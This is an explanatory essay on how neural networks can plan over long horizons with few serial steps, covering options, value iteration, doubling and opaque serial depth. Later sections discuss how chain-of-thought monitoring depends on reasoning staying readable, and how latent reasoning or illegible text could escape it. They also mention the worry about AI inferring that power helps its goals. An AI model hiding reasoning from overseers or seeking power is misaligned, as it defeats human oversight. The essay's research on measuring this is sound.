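# Planning over long horizons with few serial steps in neural networks

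## What does it mean to plan with few serial steps?

Planning is choosing an action by computing and comparing, at the moment of decision, what the alternatives would lead to. Computer programs have mostly done this one step at a time. A chess program, for example, tries a move, then a reply, then a reply to that reply. A neural network can perform millions of operations in parallel, but it passes its input through a fixed number of layers before producing an output, so it can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence. How much planning it can do within that limit depends a great deal on the size of the steps in the plan.

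Someone in Lyon at noon who has to be in Berlin by eight in the evening plans the trip in four steps: drive to the airport, fly to Berlin, take a train into town and walk to the hotel. At one bodily movement a second, the same eight hours contain 28,800 actions, such as turning a key or lifting a bag, which the traveller doesn't plan individually.

The example distinguishes quantities that are easy to confuse. The *horizon* of a decision is how far into the future the planner considers its consequences, counted in elementary time steps, and it is 28,800 under either description. *Planning depth* is the number of successive decisions the planner looks ahead, however long each one lasts, and it falls from 28,800 to four. *Serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before, and is a property of the computation rather than the plan.

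Suppose the traveller has three options at each of the four steps, which makes 81 possible trips. Working out one trip takes four predictions in a row because each depends on the one before. For example, the arrival time at the airport determines which flights are still available. But the trips don't depend on one another, so a machine with enough parallel hardware can work out all 81 at once, then find the best by comparing them in pairs over seven rounds. This takes 404 operations in total, but the longest chain of dependent operations is eleven. Planning the same trip movement by movement would take 28,800 predictions in a row before any comparisons, unless a mathematical shortcut existed.

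Eleven is a low estimate because it counts each prediction as a single operation, while a forecast such as "the drive takes forty minutes at this hour" may take a network several layers to produce. The estimate also depends on the traveller already being able to drive and knowing roughly how long driving takes.

### Layers, policies and values

Each layer of a neural network consists of many simple units. A unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to it. Units in the same layer compute in parallel, but each layer needs the output of the one before. One run through all the layers, from input to output, is called a *forward pass*. Making the layers wider allows more parallel computation, while adding layers allows more serial steps. Some problems benefit a lot from width. For example, a hundred clerks can quickly total a thousand receipts if each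 adds up ten and they then combine the totals. But a hundred people can't speed up a treasure hunt in which every note gives the hiding place of the next, because each step depends on the one before.

A language model runs one forward pass for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. If it writes out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, and reads it back before answering, each new token adds another serial pass. Without written reasoning, the number of layers in the network limits how many serial steps the model can take before it answers.

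The usual mathematical model of decisions over time is the *Markov decision process*. At each time step, an agent in state *s* takes an action *a*. The world moves to state *s′* with probability *P(s′ | s, a)*, and the agent receives a reward *r(s, a)*. The process is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. For the traveller, the state includes place, time and luggage, and traffic affects the transition probabilities. Most of the reward comes from reaching Berlin by eight.

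A *policy* maps the current state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A *value function* estimates the total future reward from a state, with later rewards usually counting for less:

*V(s)* = expected value of *r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …*

Here γ is a number a little below 1. At γ = 0.9999, a reward 10,000 steps away still keeps about 37 per cent of its weight. An agent can therefore act with a very long horizon and a planning depth of one by picking the action that maximises *r(s, a)* plus γ times the expected *V(s′)*, provided that a good value function *V* has been worked out beforehand.

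To look even one step ahead, an agent needs to know what its actions do. A *learned model* is a trained predictor of what follows an action, which lets the agent work out consequences without acting. *Search* is an explicit planning procedure that expands possible futures, often as a tree that branches at each choice. *Amortisation* moves computation earlier by training a network to output directly what a longer computation would have found. For example, a consultant who flies from Lyon to Berlin every Monday compared 81 trips months ago and now goes without comparing them again. Her choice may be excellent, but it is doubtful whether she still plans it.

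### Two senses of planning

That doubt about the consultant became a real disagreement over neural networks. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had written a long report on whether AI systems that seek power threaten humanity's future, and its argument relies heavily on planning. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* restates his definition of planning, which covers any system that uses a model of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and then carries them out. One reviewer, almost certainly the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, took this to mean that a system runs internal simulations that help it perform well. Carlsmith replied that simulations were somewhat more specific than what he had in mind.

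The argument continued in the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021). Carlsmith had supposed that a feedforward network, one whose signals run only from input to output, could do whatever people do when they plan a trip to a distant place. Garfinkel answered with two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. One version makes better decisions by using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations of the game and spends most effort on the promising ones. The other plays the move given by its trained network's policy, and more time to think in a given turn would not improve that move. Garfinkel allowed that the version without search might play as well as a human, but said the cognition underneath would be different.

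Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress who had also reviewed the report, was less sure that the bare network does no planning. He expected that a large enough network, trained for long enough, would come to simulate possible moves inside its forward pass, because the simplest circuit that scores well in training would do this. Garfinkel conceded that this was conceivable on a looser notion of planning, but had no firm view on whether extra layers would lead a network to do it. He added that planning tends to take many serial steps, and eight layers did not seem to him nearly enough for any meaningful amount of it.

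Kokotajlo agreed with him on that point, writing that eight layers did not seem enough "to do some serious sequential pondering". People take seconds or even minutes over such decisions, and he put their speed at something like 100 sequential steps per second. At that rate, ten seconds of thought takes about 1,000 steps, or 125 times the number of layers.

The comparison is fair for the kind of pondering both men had in mind, which is running through possible games move by move. It is less informative about plans with a few large steps. By a generous count, the trip to Berlin needed a chain of eleven operations, which is more than eight but far fewer than 1,000. Another commenter disputed the premise on different grounds, arguing that most of the benefit of search comes from the first few positions examined, so a network has less to reproduce than the full tree suggests. The commenter added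 that a designer who wants more depth can run the same layers again.

Carlsmith tried to settle the matter by naming the two notions after the people who held them. "Joe-planning" happens when an agent does something like simulation and its output depends on that simulation in the right way. "Ben-planning" also requires that the simulation improve the agent's overall policy. To tell them apart, he proposed giving an agent the same input twice and checking whether the simulations it ran the first time improved its second answer.

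Carlsmith's test does not quite capture Garfinkel's objection, which was that the bare network cannot use extra time to make better decisions without additional learning. AlphaGo with tree search, Garfinkel's model case of a planner, would fail the test if it discarded its search tree after every move and did not retrain, because it would process a repeated position exactly as it did the first time. The ability to use extra time in this way is worth keeping as the thick sense of planning. In the thin sense, a system plans if it computes consequences when it decides and those consequences help determine what it does.

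We can test whether a system plans in the thick sense by freezing its weights, showing it a position, and comparing the moves it chooses after one second with those it chooses after a minute. If the moves improve, the system plans in the thick sense. A chess network without search fails this test however well it plays, because it performs one fixed computation and returns the same probabilities however much time it has. If the same network is put inside a tree search, the combined system passes without any change to the weights.

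Testing whether a network plans in the thin sense requires examining its internal activity. In some chess positions, sacrificing a knight is right only because a rook gives mate two moves later. Researchers can look for internal activity that represents the rook's later move and suppress any they find. If the network then stops preferring the sacrifice, but its judgement of unrelated positions doesn't change, its choice depended on a consequence it computed during the forward pass. If the preference survives, the network may have seen enough similar positions in training to recognise the sacrifice without computing the later move. A chess network without search could give either result, and its architecture and playing strength are not enough to predict which.

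The thin sense needs the words "when it decides" because training selects for good outcomes, so consequences have shaped every trained policy at some point. Without those words, the consultant's Monday habit would count as planning. The thin sense still has no sharp boundary. Carlsmith required the output to depend on the simulations "in the right way" and admitted that his definition was not ideal.

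He still had a reason to care more about the thin sense. He worried that a system would infer, while modelling the world, that more power would help it reach its goals, and a single round of modelling might be enough for that. He accepted that a planner that goes on to improve its own policy is scarier, since its behaviour can change without new data. He treated adjustable thinking time as a further and largely separate matter.

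### The next token and the forward pass

*Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, a discussion between LessWrong users habryka and dxu, returns to the question with language models instead of Go programs. With GPT-4 in mind, they discuss whether a system trained to predict one token at a time can pursue distant goals.

habryka's first difficulty was with depth. Most kinds of search are recurrent, in that later steps work on the results of earlier ones, and a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) is not recurrent in that way within one pass. habryka could picture a search spread over a whole written answer but had trouble picturing one inside a single forward pass.

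Training posed a second difficulty. In its main phase of training, a language model predicts each token of a text that already exists, so its choice of token doesn't affect the ones that follow. habryka called such models "1-token reasoners". People learn to repeat a problem to themselves to keep it in mind, but a model learns this habit only to the extent that the texts it imitates show it.

A commenter objected that a text's probability is the product of its next-token probabilities,

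*P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)*,

so that a model with every next-token probability right also has the right probabilities for whole texts. habryka answered that the claim was about incentives: this training gives a model no reason to write an unlikely token because it would make later tokens easier to get right. That seems correct for the tokens themselves. It does not carry over to the model's internal states, because a transformer consults its earlier internal states when it predicts later tokens, and errors on the later tokens do adjust how it computes the earlier states. Training can therefore reward a model for silently preparing material that it will need further on.

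dxu thought that habryka was reading too much into the form of the task. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, also outputs nothing but probabilities for the next move. But its training target was the result of a search over 800 positions, so dxu expected its internal computation to contain at least something that looks past the next move. dxu granted that the network's predictions would stop improving at some point, and that attaching a real search would then still help. A human brain is no different, on this view, since it too can do only a finite amount of computation in half a second, and general reasoning has to come from running such short bursts one after another. AlphaZero also gave dxu a reason to think that short bursts can combine: its forward passes go on producing better moves in search trees far larger than the 800 positions it trained on.

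By the end, neither habryka nor dxu denied that a forward pass could contain search. habryka said that a single forward pass could do every task people can do, though it might have to be very long, and dxu said that a large enough model has enough "time" inside the pass for some searchlike behaviour. They still disagreed about whether next-token training would lead a model to develop search, and whether what a model learns to predict one token will combine into long reasoning. Neither claimed much confidence. habryka did expect that a modest amount of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outcome of a whole answer, would teach it to keep reminding itself of the problem. Laboratories now routinely train their leading models this way, so the worry about training is much weaker for written reasoning, though the worry about a single pass is harder to dismiss.

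In a distinction that applies to the trip to Berlin, dxu suggested that a heuristic takes a constant amount of time, while reasoning about outcomes takes an amount that grows with the task's time horizon. If so, a forward pass, which always takes the same time, can only reason about outcomes up to some horizon. But the time needed grows with the horizon only if the steps stay the same size. With larger steps, it grows with the number of decisions instead, and four decisions may cover eight hours or a year.

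### Speed, neurons and oversight

A long chain of operations causes delay. More hardware lets more operations run at once, but it doesn't shorten the longest chain. WaveNet, DeepMind's early speech synthesiser, produced audio one sample at a time, which made it too slow for live speech until engineers trained a more parallel network to imitate it. Cars and robot arms also have to act by a deadline, and a planner that needs eleven operations in a row can meet deadlines that are too short for one that needs thousands.

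The same calculation applies to brains, whose components are much slower. At Kokotajlo's rate of 100 serial steps a second, a person who decides in half a second has time for about 50. When people choose a route that quickly, either the planning fits into about 50 serial steps or they did most of the work on earlier occasions.

The answer also matters to people who oversee AI systems, many of whom rely on reading a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intent. This works only if the reasoning that matters appears in the text. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out a way to measure how much serial thinking a model could do without putting it into words. It builds on Google DeepMind's definition of this depth as the length of the longest path through the computation that does not pass through something people can read,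 such as a written token. In a standard transformer, that length is proportional to the number of layers. A low figure is reassuring about long calculations, because a model would have to write them down to finish them, but less so about long-term plans, because a plan of four steps needs the same chain of predictions whether each step lasts an hour or a month.

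## How do larger time steps shorten the computation?

Planning in hours instead of seconds reduces the number of serial steps only if the planner can predict the result of each hour at once. If it has to simulate the hour second by second, the chain of operations is as long as before.

### Options

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gives the standard formal definition of a large step, which it calls an *option*. An option has three parts: a set *I* of states in which it can start, a policy *π* to follow while it runs, and a rule *β* that gives the probability of stopping in each state. For example, the option "drive to the airport" can start wherever the traveller has a car. Its policy covers steering, braking and changing lanes. It stops with probability 1 at the airport and with probability 0 on the open road, unless the car breaks down. An option is more flexible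 than a fixed list of movements because its policy responds to each new state. A single action also counts as an option that always stops after one time step.

To plan with an option, an agent needs two predictions about it. One is the discounted reward that it collects on the way. If option *o* starts in state *s* and lasts *k* time steps, this is

*r(s, o)* = expected value of *r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁*

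The other combines where the option ends with how long it takes to get there:

*p(s′ | s, o)* = sum over *k* of *γᵏ* × (probability that *o* ends in *s′* after exactly *k* steps)

Suppose the drive takes either 40 or 60 minutes, with equal probability, and γ is 0.9999 per second. The time of day is part of the traveller's state, so the option has two possible end states. The earlier arrival, after 2,400 seconds, gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.9999²⁴⁰⁰, or 0.393, and the later one gets 0.349. The weights add up to 0.742 instead of 1 because they include the discount for time spent driving.

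With these two predictions, the value of a state under the best choice of options satisfies a *Bellman equation*, which relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

*V(s)* = maximum over *o* of [ *r(s, o)* + sum over *s′* of *p(s′ | s, o) · V(s′)* ]

The equation has the same form for single actions. *Value iteration* uses it to plan. It starts with a guess at the value of every state, then repeatedly computes new guesses by putting the current ones into the right-hand side. Updating one state's value this way is called a *backup*, and a *sweep* backs up every state in parallel. A backup through a single action brings information from one time step ahead, while a backup through the drive to the airport brings it from at least 2,400 steps ahead, because *r* and *p* already include everything that happens on the way.

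Sutton and colleagues showed this effect on a grid of four rooms connected by hallways, where each move goes in the wrong direction one time in three. They gave the planner eight options, two per room, each leading to one of the room's two hallways, and an accurate model of each option. When the goal was in a hallway, the planner found the best policy for every cell in two sweeps. When it used single moves instead, accurate values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per sweep, so most cells still had their initial value of zero after two sweeps.

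### Counting the steps on a row of cells

We can count every operation in a simpler world, a row of 64 cells with the start in cell 1 and the goal in cell 64. The agent can move one cell left or right, so the shortest route takes 63 moves. Each move adds 1 to the distance, with no discounting, so planning means finding each cell's distance to the goal. Initially, the goal has distance 0 and every other cell has distance infinity.

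In ordinary value iteration, each cell takes the smaller of its neighbours' distances and adds 1, which is two operations in series. All the cells can do this at the same time. The first sweep gives cell 63 its correct distance, the second gives cell 62 its own, and cell 1 has to wait until sweep 63:

63 sweeps × 2 operations = 126 operations in series

Some neural networks carry out this procedure. A *value iteration network* repeats a pair of layers, and each repetition is one sweep. The first layer combines the values of neighbouring cells and the second takes a maximum. Schleich, Klamt and Behnke (2019), in *Value Iteration Networks on Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, point out that the number of sweeps has to grow with the length of the path, which had limited these networks to small maps. They kept full detail around the robot and used larger cells further away, so values had to pass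 through fewer cells. Their network could then plan on maps up to 16 times larger. Each large cell carried several learned features to make up for the lost detail. Another design that used coarse maps without such features did considerably worse on difficult maps.

Options shorten the row in time instead of space. Suppose the planner has seven stored options of nine moves each, starting at cells 1, 10, 19, 28, 37, 46 and 55. Each ends where the next begins, and the last ends at the goal. For each starting cell, a sweep adds 9 to the distance at the option's far end, compares the total with the distance already on record, and keeps the smaller. Cell 55 gets its distance of 9 in the first sweep, cell 46 gets 18 in the second, and cell 1 gets 63 in the seventh:

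7 sweeps × 2 operations = 14 operations in series

Total work also falls, from about 8,000 operations to 98, leaving aside the cost of building the options.

If the goal moves to cell 60, where no option ends, the planner also needs single moves. The distance to the goal spreads back from cell 60 to cell 55 in five sweeps using single moves, then to cell 1 in six sweeps using options, for a total of 11 sweeps instead of 59. Cells where options start now have three choices to compare, so each sweep takes three operations in series. The total is 33 serial operations, compared with 118 for single moves alone. When Sutton and colleagues put the goal in the middle of a room, planning likewise went cell by cell for two sweeps until it reached a hallway, and then room by room.

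A count of 14 also assumes that looking up the result of an option takes one operation. In *Improving planning and MBRL with temporally-extended actions*, Chatterjee and Khardon (2025) use a planner that chooses each action together with its duration. With two possible actions and a horizon of *H* time steps, there are 2ᴴ plans to consider, but only 2ᴴᐟᵐ if each action lasts *m* steps. For 60 steps and actions of ten steps each, the number drops from more than a billion billion to 64, although the planner can no longer change course within an action. Running a one-step simulator in a loop still took time that grew with the action's duration, so they trained a network to predict the state at the end of the action, and the reward collected during it, in constant time.

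Repeated doubling shortens the chain without stored options. The planner keeps a table of the distances between all pairs of cells, and at first it fills in only those pairs that are one move apart. In every round it then looks for the best halfway cell *m* for each pair:

new *D(a, b)* = minimum over *m* of [ *D(a, m) + D(m, b)* ]

After one round, the table is correct for all pairs up to two moves apart, then up to four, eight, 16, 32 and 64. There are 4,096 pairs with 64 candidates each for the halfway cell, so a round contains 262,144 additions, which can all run at the same time. Comparing 64 totals in pairs to find the smallest takes six levels. A round therefore needs one addition and six comparisons in series:

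6 rounds × 7 operations = 42 operations in series

The chain is a third as long as in ordinary value iteration, but the total work rises to about 3.1 million operations, nearly 400 times as much. Some of this goes into finding the distance between every pair of cells. On a row of 1,024 cells, doubling would need 110 operations in series instead of 2,046, but each round would take more than a billion additions. How generally width can replace depth in this way is a question about *circuit classes*, which group problems by the size and depth of the circuits that can solve them.

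### Planning from the middle outwards

In *Sub-Goal Trees*, Jurgenson, Avner and colleagues (2020) proved that the doubling rule finds all the shortest distances on any network of *N* places in log₂ *N* rounds, as long as no loop has a negative total length. They then used the same idea to generate a route. Given a start and a goal, a trained neural network predicts a state halfway between them, then the middle of each half, then of each quarter, and so on. Predictions for different stretches are independent, so they can run in parallel. On the row of 64 cells, six rounds would fill in all 62 cells between start and goal, while predicting each cell from the one before would take 62 rounds. Each prediction is a full forward pass, so the serial depth is six times that of the neural network.

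Splitting also makes a route less sensitive to errors. If every update to the table of distances can be wrong by up to ε, the final distances can be wrong by an amount proportional to *N*ε, whether the planner doubles or goes step by step. But Jurgenson and colleagues showed that when the planner uses those distances to build a route, the route's extra length is at most 4*N* log₂ *N* times ε with splitting, while it can grow with *N*² when the route is built one step at a time. A step-by-step route can drift because each prediction starts where the last one ended. Splitting divides the route into ever shorter stretches, and the errors shrink as the stretches do.

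The Floyd–Warshall algorithm finds the same table of distances with less work, by a factor of log *N*. But it tries candidate halfway points one at a time, which on the row makes a chain of 128 operations, slightly longer than that of ordinary value iteration. Jurgenson and colleagues also found it unstable with learned distances, because it can't recover from a distance that is too short. Their own method works only in worlds without chance. When moves can have random outcomes, no halfway state is certain to be reached, so a planner can't join two half-routes and be sure that they meet.

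Parascandolo, Buesing and colleagues (2020), in *Divide-and-Conquer Monte Carlo Tree Search For Goal-Directed Planning*, allow for chance by working with probabilities of success. Their planner has a low-level policy that can attempt to reach any nearby state, and an oracle that gives the probability *v(a, b)* that this policy gets from *a* to *b*. A plan is a list of subgoals, and its score is the product of the probabilities for each leg. The best score obeys

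*v\*(a, b)* = maximum over *m* of *v\*(a, m) · v\*(m, b)*

where *m* can also be empty, meaning that the policy heads straight for *b*. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum and the maximum into a minimum, which gives the doubling rule again. Trying every *m* would be too expensive in a large world, so a trained network proposes promising subgoals and a tree search concentrates on those.

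Before training, this planner and an ordinary one that chose its subgoals in order each solved less than 2 per cent of mazes on a 21 × 21 grid, with 200 calls to the oracle per maze. After training, the divide-and-conquer planner did much better, and it needed five to ten times fewer training episodes to reach any given level of performance. In a harder version, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through the maze, and Parascandolo and colleagues could not train the ordinary planner successfully. It kept placing subgoals too close to the last one, even in long corridors that the walking policy could cross unaided, while the divide-and-conquer planner converged on longer steps.

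These results are better evidence about choosing subgoals than about serial depth. The two halves of a plan can be worked out in parallel, but each pass of the search uses scores from earlier passes, so the passes must run in sequence. The method also relies on the oracle. If the learned oracle overestimates the chances of success for some legs, the planner will favor those legs.

### Storing the long run

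A planner can also store the long-run consequences of a whole way of behaving, so that it has nothing left to simulate. The idea goes back to Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, who argued that a learner should treat two states as similar if similar states follow them. The *successor representation* is a table of how often an agent that follows a given policy will visit each state in future, with later visits counting for less:

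*M(s, s′)* = expected value of the sum over *t* of *γᵗ* × (1 if the agent is in *s′* at time *t*, otherwise 0)

The value of a state is then a weighted sum of the rewards *R* available everywhere:

*V(s)* = sum over *s′* of *M(s, s′) · R(s′)*

On the row of 64 cells, this takes one multiplication and six levels of addition, or seven operations in series. If the reward moves, the agent can revalue its position with seven more operations, without a sweep.

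Filling in the table takes longer, but doubling helps here too. If *T* is the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under the policy, and *I* now stands for the identity matrix,

*M* = *I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + …* = *(I − γT)⁻¹*

The sum of the first 2*n* terms equals the sum of the first *n*, plus the same sum multiplied by *(γT)ⁿ*. Each round of matrix multiplication can therefore double the number of terms, so six rounds give 64, enough to cover a walk along the whole row. This works even when a move may not lead to the intended state, because the policy is already fixed and the calculation doesn't require choosing halfway points.

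A table is out of the question for a robot, whose joints can take a continuous range of positions. Janner, Mordatch and Levine (2020), in *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction*, trained networks to do the same job by sampling. Imagine that a process ends with probability 1 − γ after every time step. Their γ-model takes the current state and action and outputs a random draw of the state in which the process ends. The distribution of those draws is

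*μ(s′ | s, a)* = *(1 − γ)* × sum over *k* ≥ 1 of *γᵏ⁻¹* × (probability of being in *s′* after *k* steps)

This is the successor representation multiplied by 1 − γ, except that the count starts one step later. The network learns from single steps. With probability 1 − γ, its training target is the state that actually came next, and with probability γ, the target is a sample from the network's own prediction starting from that next state.

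At γ = 0.99, a one-step model must run 299 steps in a row to cover 95 per cent of this distribution, while a γ-model needs one forward pass. Between these extremes, a model trained with a smaller γ can reproduce the distribution for a larger one through several draws in a row, suitably weighted. By Janner and colleagues' formula, a model trained at γ = 0.9 covers the same 95 per cent in 29 steps. A γ-model still accumulates errors, but it does so during training, as it learns from its own imperfect predictions, whereas a one-step model does so when the agent uses it.

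The successor representation and the γ-model both assume a policy. Suppose the stored table describes an agent that always moves right, and a reward appears at cell 10 when the agent is at cell 30. In the table, the agent never visits cell 10 from cell 30, so the reward adds nothing to the value of its position, though it is only 20 moves away. Because γ-models condition on the first action, the agent can compare first actions, but the predictions still assume that it follows the old policy afterward. An option also fixes a policy, but only until the option ends. The planner can then choose again, so it can build a route that nobody has taken before.

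### What do larger steps cost?

Agents usually build options during training, and counts like the 14 operations on the row leave this work out. On the row, it would add only 18 operations in series, because value iteration within one stretch of nine moves takes nine sweeps of two operations each, and all seven stretches can run at once. With the 14 operations for planning, the total is 32, still far below 126. But this assumes that someone has already decided where the stretches begin and end. In larger worlds, learning a reliable policy for each option can also take a lot of experience, which is worthwhile only if the agent uses the option many times.

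A planner that considers only its options may miss the best plan. On the row with the goal at cell 60, for example, no plan made only of nine-move options ends at the goal. Sutton and colleagues prove that when the option models are correct, a plan achieves the value computed for it, but this value can be lower than what single actions could achieve. Allowing single actions as well removes the gap but adds more choices in each state. Sutton and colleagues also show that an agent can do better than its plan if, at each time step during an option, it compares the value of continuing with the value of switching, and switches when that is higher. For example, a traveller who hears on the car radio that all flights are cancelled can make a new plan before reaching the airport.

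Adding options doesn't always make planning faster. Each option adds an evaluation in every state where it can start, and Sutton and colleagues cite work in which adding options slowed value iteration when the initial value estimates were too optimistic.

Choosing the options well is harder than planning with them. In *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) study *point options*, which start in exactly one state and end in exactly one, like the seven on the row. They consider how to find the fewest options that let value iteration reach correct values for every state within a given number of sweeps, and how to find the *k* options that minimize the number of sweeps. Both problems are NP-hard even in a deterministic world, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in its size.

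The proof uses the set cover problem, which is to pick the fewest sets from a collection that together contain every element. Jinnai and colleagues build an environment with one state for each element and one for each set. Each element's state has a move to the state of every set that contains it, and each set's state is two moves from the goal. Adding an option that jumps from a set's state straight to the goal lets the values of all that set's elements settle within two sweeps. Finding the fewest options that do this for every element is therefore the same as finding the fewest sets that cover every element.

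Even in this row of cells, it isn't obvious which options are best. With the nine-move options and single moves together, all 64 cells have correct distances after 14 sweeps. Seven options that each run straight to the goal, from cells 7, 15, 23, 31, 39, 47 and 55, reduce this to eight sweeps. But they are useful only for that goal, while the nine-move options also help an agent going from cell 1 to cell 37, for example.

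NP-hardness concerns the worst case. In the small grids that Jinnai and colleagues tested, simple rules of thumb did well. In the four-room world, options that begin at bottlenecks such as hallways came close to the best possible set. Networks can also learn options from experience, without a guarantee that those options are the best. Looking for the best options makes little sense for a single problem, though, because value iteration solves the problem in time polynomial in the number of states. Jinnai and colleagues say that even their approximate methods for choosing options take more computation than value iteration.

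### How much search do larger steps save?

Before options had their modern definition, AI researchers worked with *macro-operators*, sequences of moves stored as a unit. Korf (1985) proposed searching for such sequences as a general method of learning, and used the 2 × 2 × 2 version of Rubik's Cube to show why they are needed. Solving the cube can be divided into subgoals, one for each corner piece. But every known solution method disturbs pieces already in place, so a program that never undoes a completed subgoal gets stuck. A macro can disturb those pieces partway through because it puts them back before it ends.

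The saving comes from replacing a product with a sum. With one corner held fixed, the first of the other seven can be in any of seven places and turned in any of three ways, which makes 21 cases. The next five corners have 18, 15, 12, 9 and 6 cases, and the last is then forced. Multiplying these numbers gives the cube's 3,674,160 arrangements, but a table with one entry per case has only 81 entries, their sum, and six of those are "do nothing". A solver with this table needs at most six serial look-ups and no search. Its solutions are often longer than necessary. It also relies on the macro for one piece working wherever the unplaced pieces are, which is not true in many problems.

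Craig Knoblock's *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* shows that a related method, solving a simplified version of a problem and then filling in the detail, can reduce an exponential search space to a linear one. In the row, a search that tries every sequence of 63 left and right moves, without checking for repeated cells, has about nine billion billion sequences to consider. Given the seven landmarks, it has 512 for each stretch of nine moves, or 3,584 in total. Doubling the length of the row would roughly square the number of sequences without landmarks and roughly double the number with them.

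That reduction assumes that the planner can solve each stretch without undoing another, and that it never has to abandon the simplified plan while filling in the detail. Knoblock acknowledged that these assumptions are hard to guarantee in general, and later work confirmed that this kind of abstraction can't always avoid exponential search. He proposed a weaker property, *monotonicity*, as a guide to choosing simplifications. Roughly, it requires that filling in the detail leave the simplified plan intact.

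His algorithm for finding such simplifications worked on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With six discs, the shortest solution takes 63 moves, as many as the row. The largest disc moves only once, at move 32, in the middle of the solution. Each half is a five-disc puzzle with its own middle move, so a planner that works from the largest disc down can write out all 63 moves in six rounds.

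## What limits does serial depth set in theory?

Planning a route along the row of 64 cells took between 14 and 126 serial operations, depending on the method. Whether a method fits into a forward pass depends on how many serial operations the pass contains. The number of layers is only a rough guide to this, because one layer can contain far more serial operations than another and designers disagree about what counts as a layer.

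### Measuring the depth of a network

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count simple operations instead. They treat a network as a circuit made of gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them or taking the larger one, or applies a function to a single number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Since many circuits can compute the same function, the depth of a network that computes *f* is that of the shallowest:

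*Depth(f)* = minimum over circuits *C* that compute *f* of (longest path in *C*)

The size of *C* must be at most polynomial in the number of parameters in the network. Otherwise every network would count as shallow, because *C* could be an enormous table listing the output for every possible input.

A small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output needs 9 operations in series. A unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function, which takes two operations. A unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by their weights in parallel, adds the products in two rounds, and applies its function, which takes four. The output unit does the same without the function, which takes three.

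*Opaque serial depth* counts only the serial steps between two readable points, so for a language model that reasons in text, it's the depth of the forward pass that produces a single token. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is intractable, but the depth of any circuit that computes the same function is an upper bound. For Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds of 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. The length of the text adds little to these bounds. In the smallest model, it contributes 8 log₂ *T* operations for *T* tokens, or 120 of the 4,490 at the maximum of 32,768 tokens.

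These operations are much smaller than the steps of a plan. The smallest Gemma 3 has 26 layers with about 173 operations each, many of which add up long lists of products. If predicting the result of one action took three layers, a forward pass could make eight predictions in a row. That would be enough for the trip to Berlin in four large steps, but far too few for 28,800 movements.

Other architectures allow much longer chains. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare how the depth grows with the number of layers *L*, the number of tokens *T* and the size *D* of the internal state for each token:

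Transformer: *L* × (log *T* + log *D*)

Recurrent network: (*L* + *T*) × log *D*

Latent chain of thought: *L* × *T* × (log *T* + log *D*), where *T* in the first factor counts only the reasoning steps

A recurrent network passes its internal state from each token to the next, so a path can go up a layer or across to the next token, at most *L* times up and *T* times across. With a latent chain of thought, the model feeds its last internal state back into its first layer instead of writing a token, so a path can climb through all the layers again at every step. For 100 layers and 10,000 steps, leaving out the logarithms, the longest path is 100 in a standard transformer, 10,100 in a recurrent network and 1,000,000 with a latent chain of thought. If a model can also store unreadable memories and build on them in later conversations, the number of layers and steps in one conversation no longer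 limits the length of the path.

All of this depends on which points people can read, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that partly to judgement. Redwood Research proposes a fixed rule, under which a point counts as readable only if pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, the model has no new kinds of output beyond that material, and developers have not changed it to treat the tokens as some other kind of data. Developers can apply this rule before they train a model. But reinforcement learning can make the written reasoning illegible without changing the measured depth, so a low depth does not guarantee that people will understand the reasoning.

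Redwood Research also allows more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. The activations in Gemma 3 have 16 bits, so a gate can take four of them at once, and several simple operations can share a gate. The smallest Gemma 3 then has a serial depth of 1,954, less than half the other figure for the same model. Ratios between models measured in the same way are therefore more informative than the absolute numbers.

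Across open-weight models, Redwood Research finds that depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used for each token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth would grow about 22 per cent a year, doubling every three to four years. No open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth of more than 17,000 serial operations. Two recent models are unusually deep for their number of layers. Kimi-K3 gets extra depth from layers that resemble recurrent ones, which Redwood Research finds somewhat concerning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 12,200 operations come from repeatedly rescaling sets of 16 numbers, without using learned parameters. Redwood Research considers this a flaw in the measure, because such a calculation can't contain dangerous reasoning.

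The depth of closed models isn't public, but OpenAI's chief scientist has said that its current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, have a depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

### Which problems need depth?

A network's depth is fixed once it's built, but planning problems vary in size. Complexity theorists study how the depth a problem requires grows with the size of its input. A problem is in *P* if an ordinary computer can solve it in a number of steps polynomial in the input size. *NC* contains the problems in P that parallelise well, meaning that circuits of polynomial size can solve them with a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size. Finding shortest paths is in NC because it can be done by repeated doubling, the method that found all the distances on the row in six rounds.

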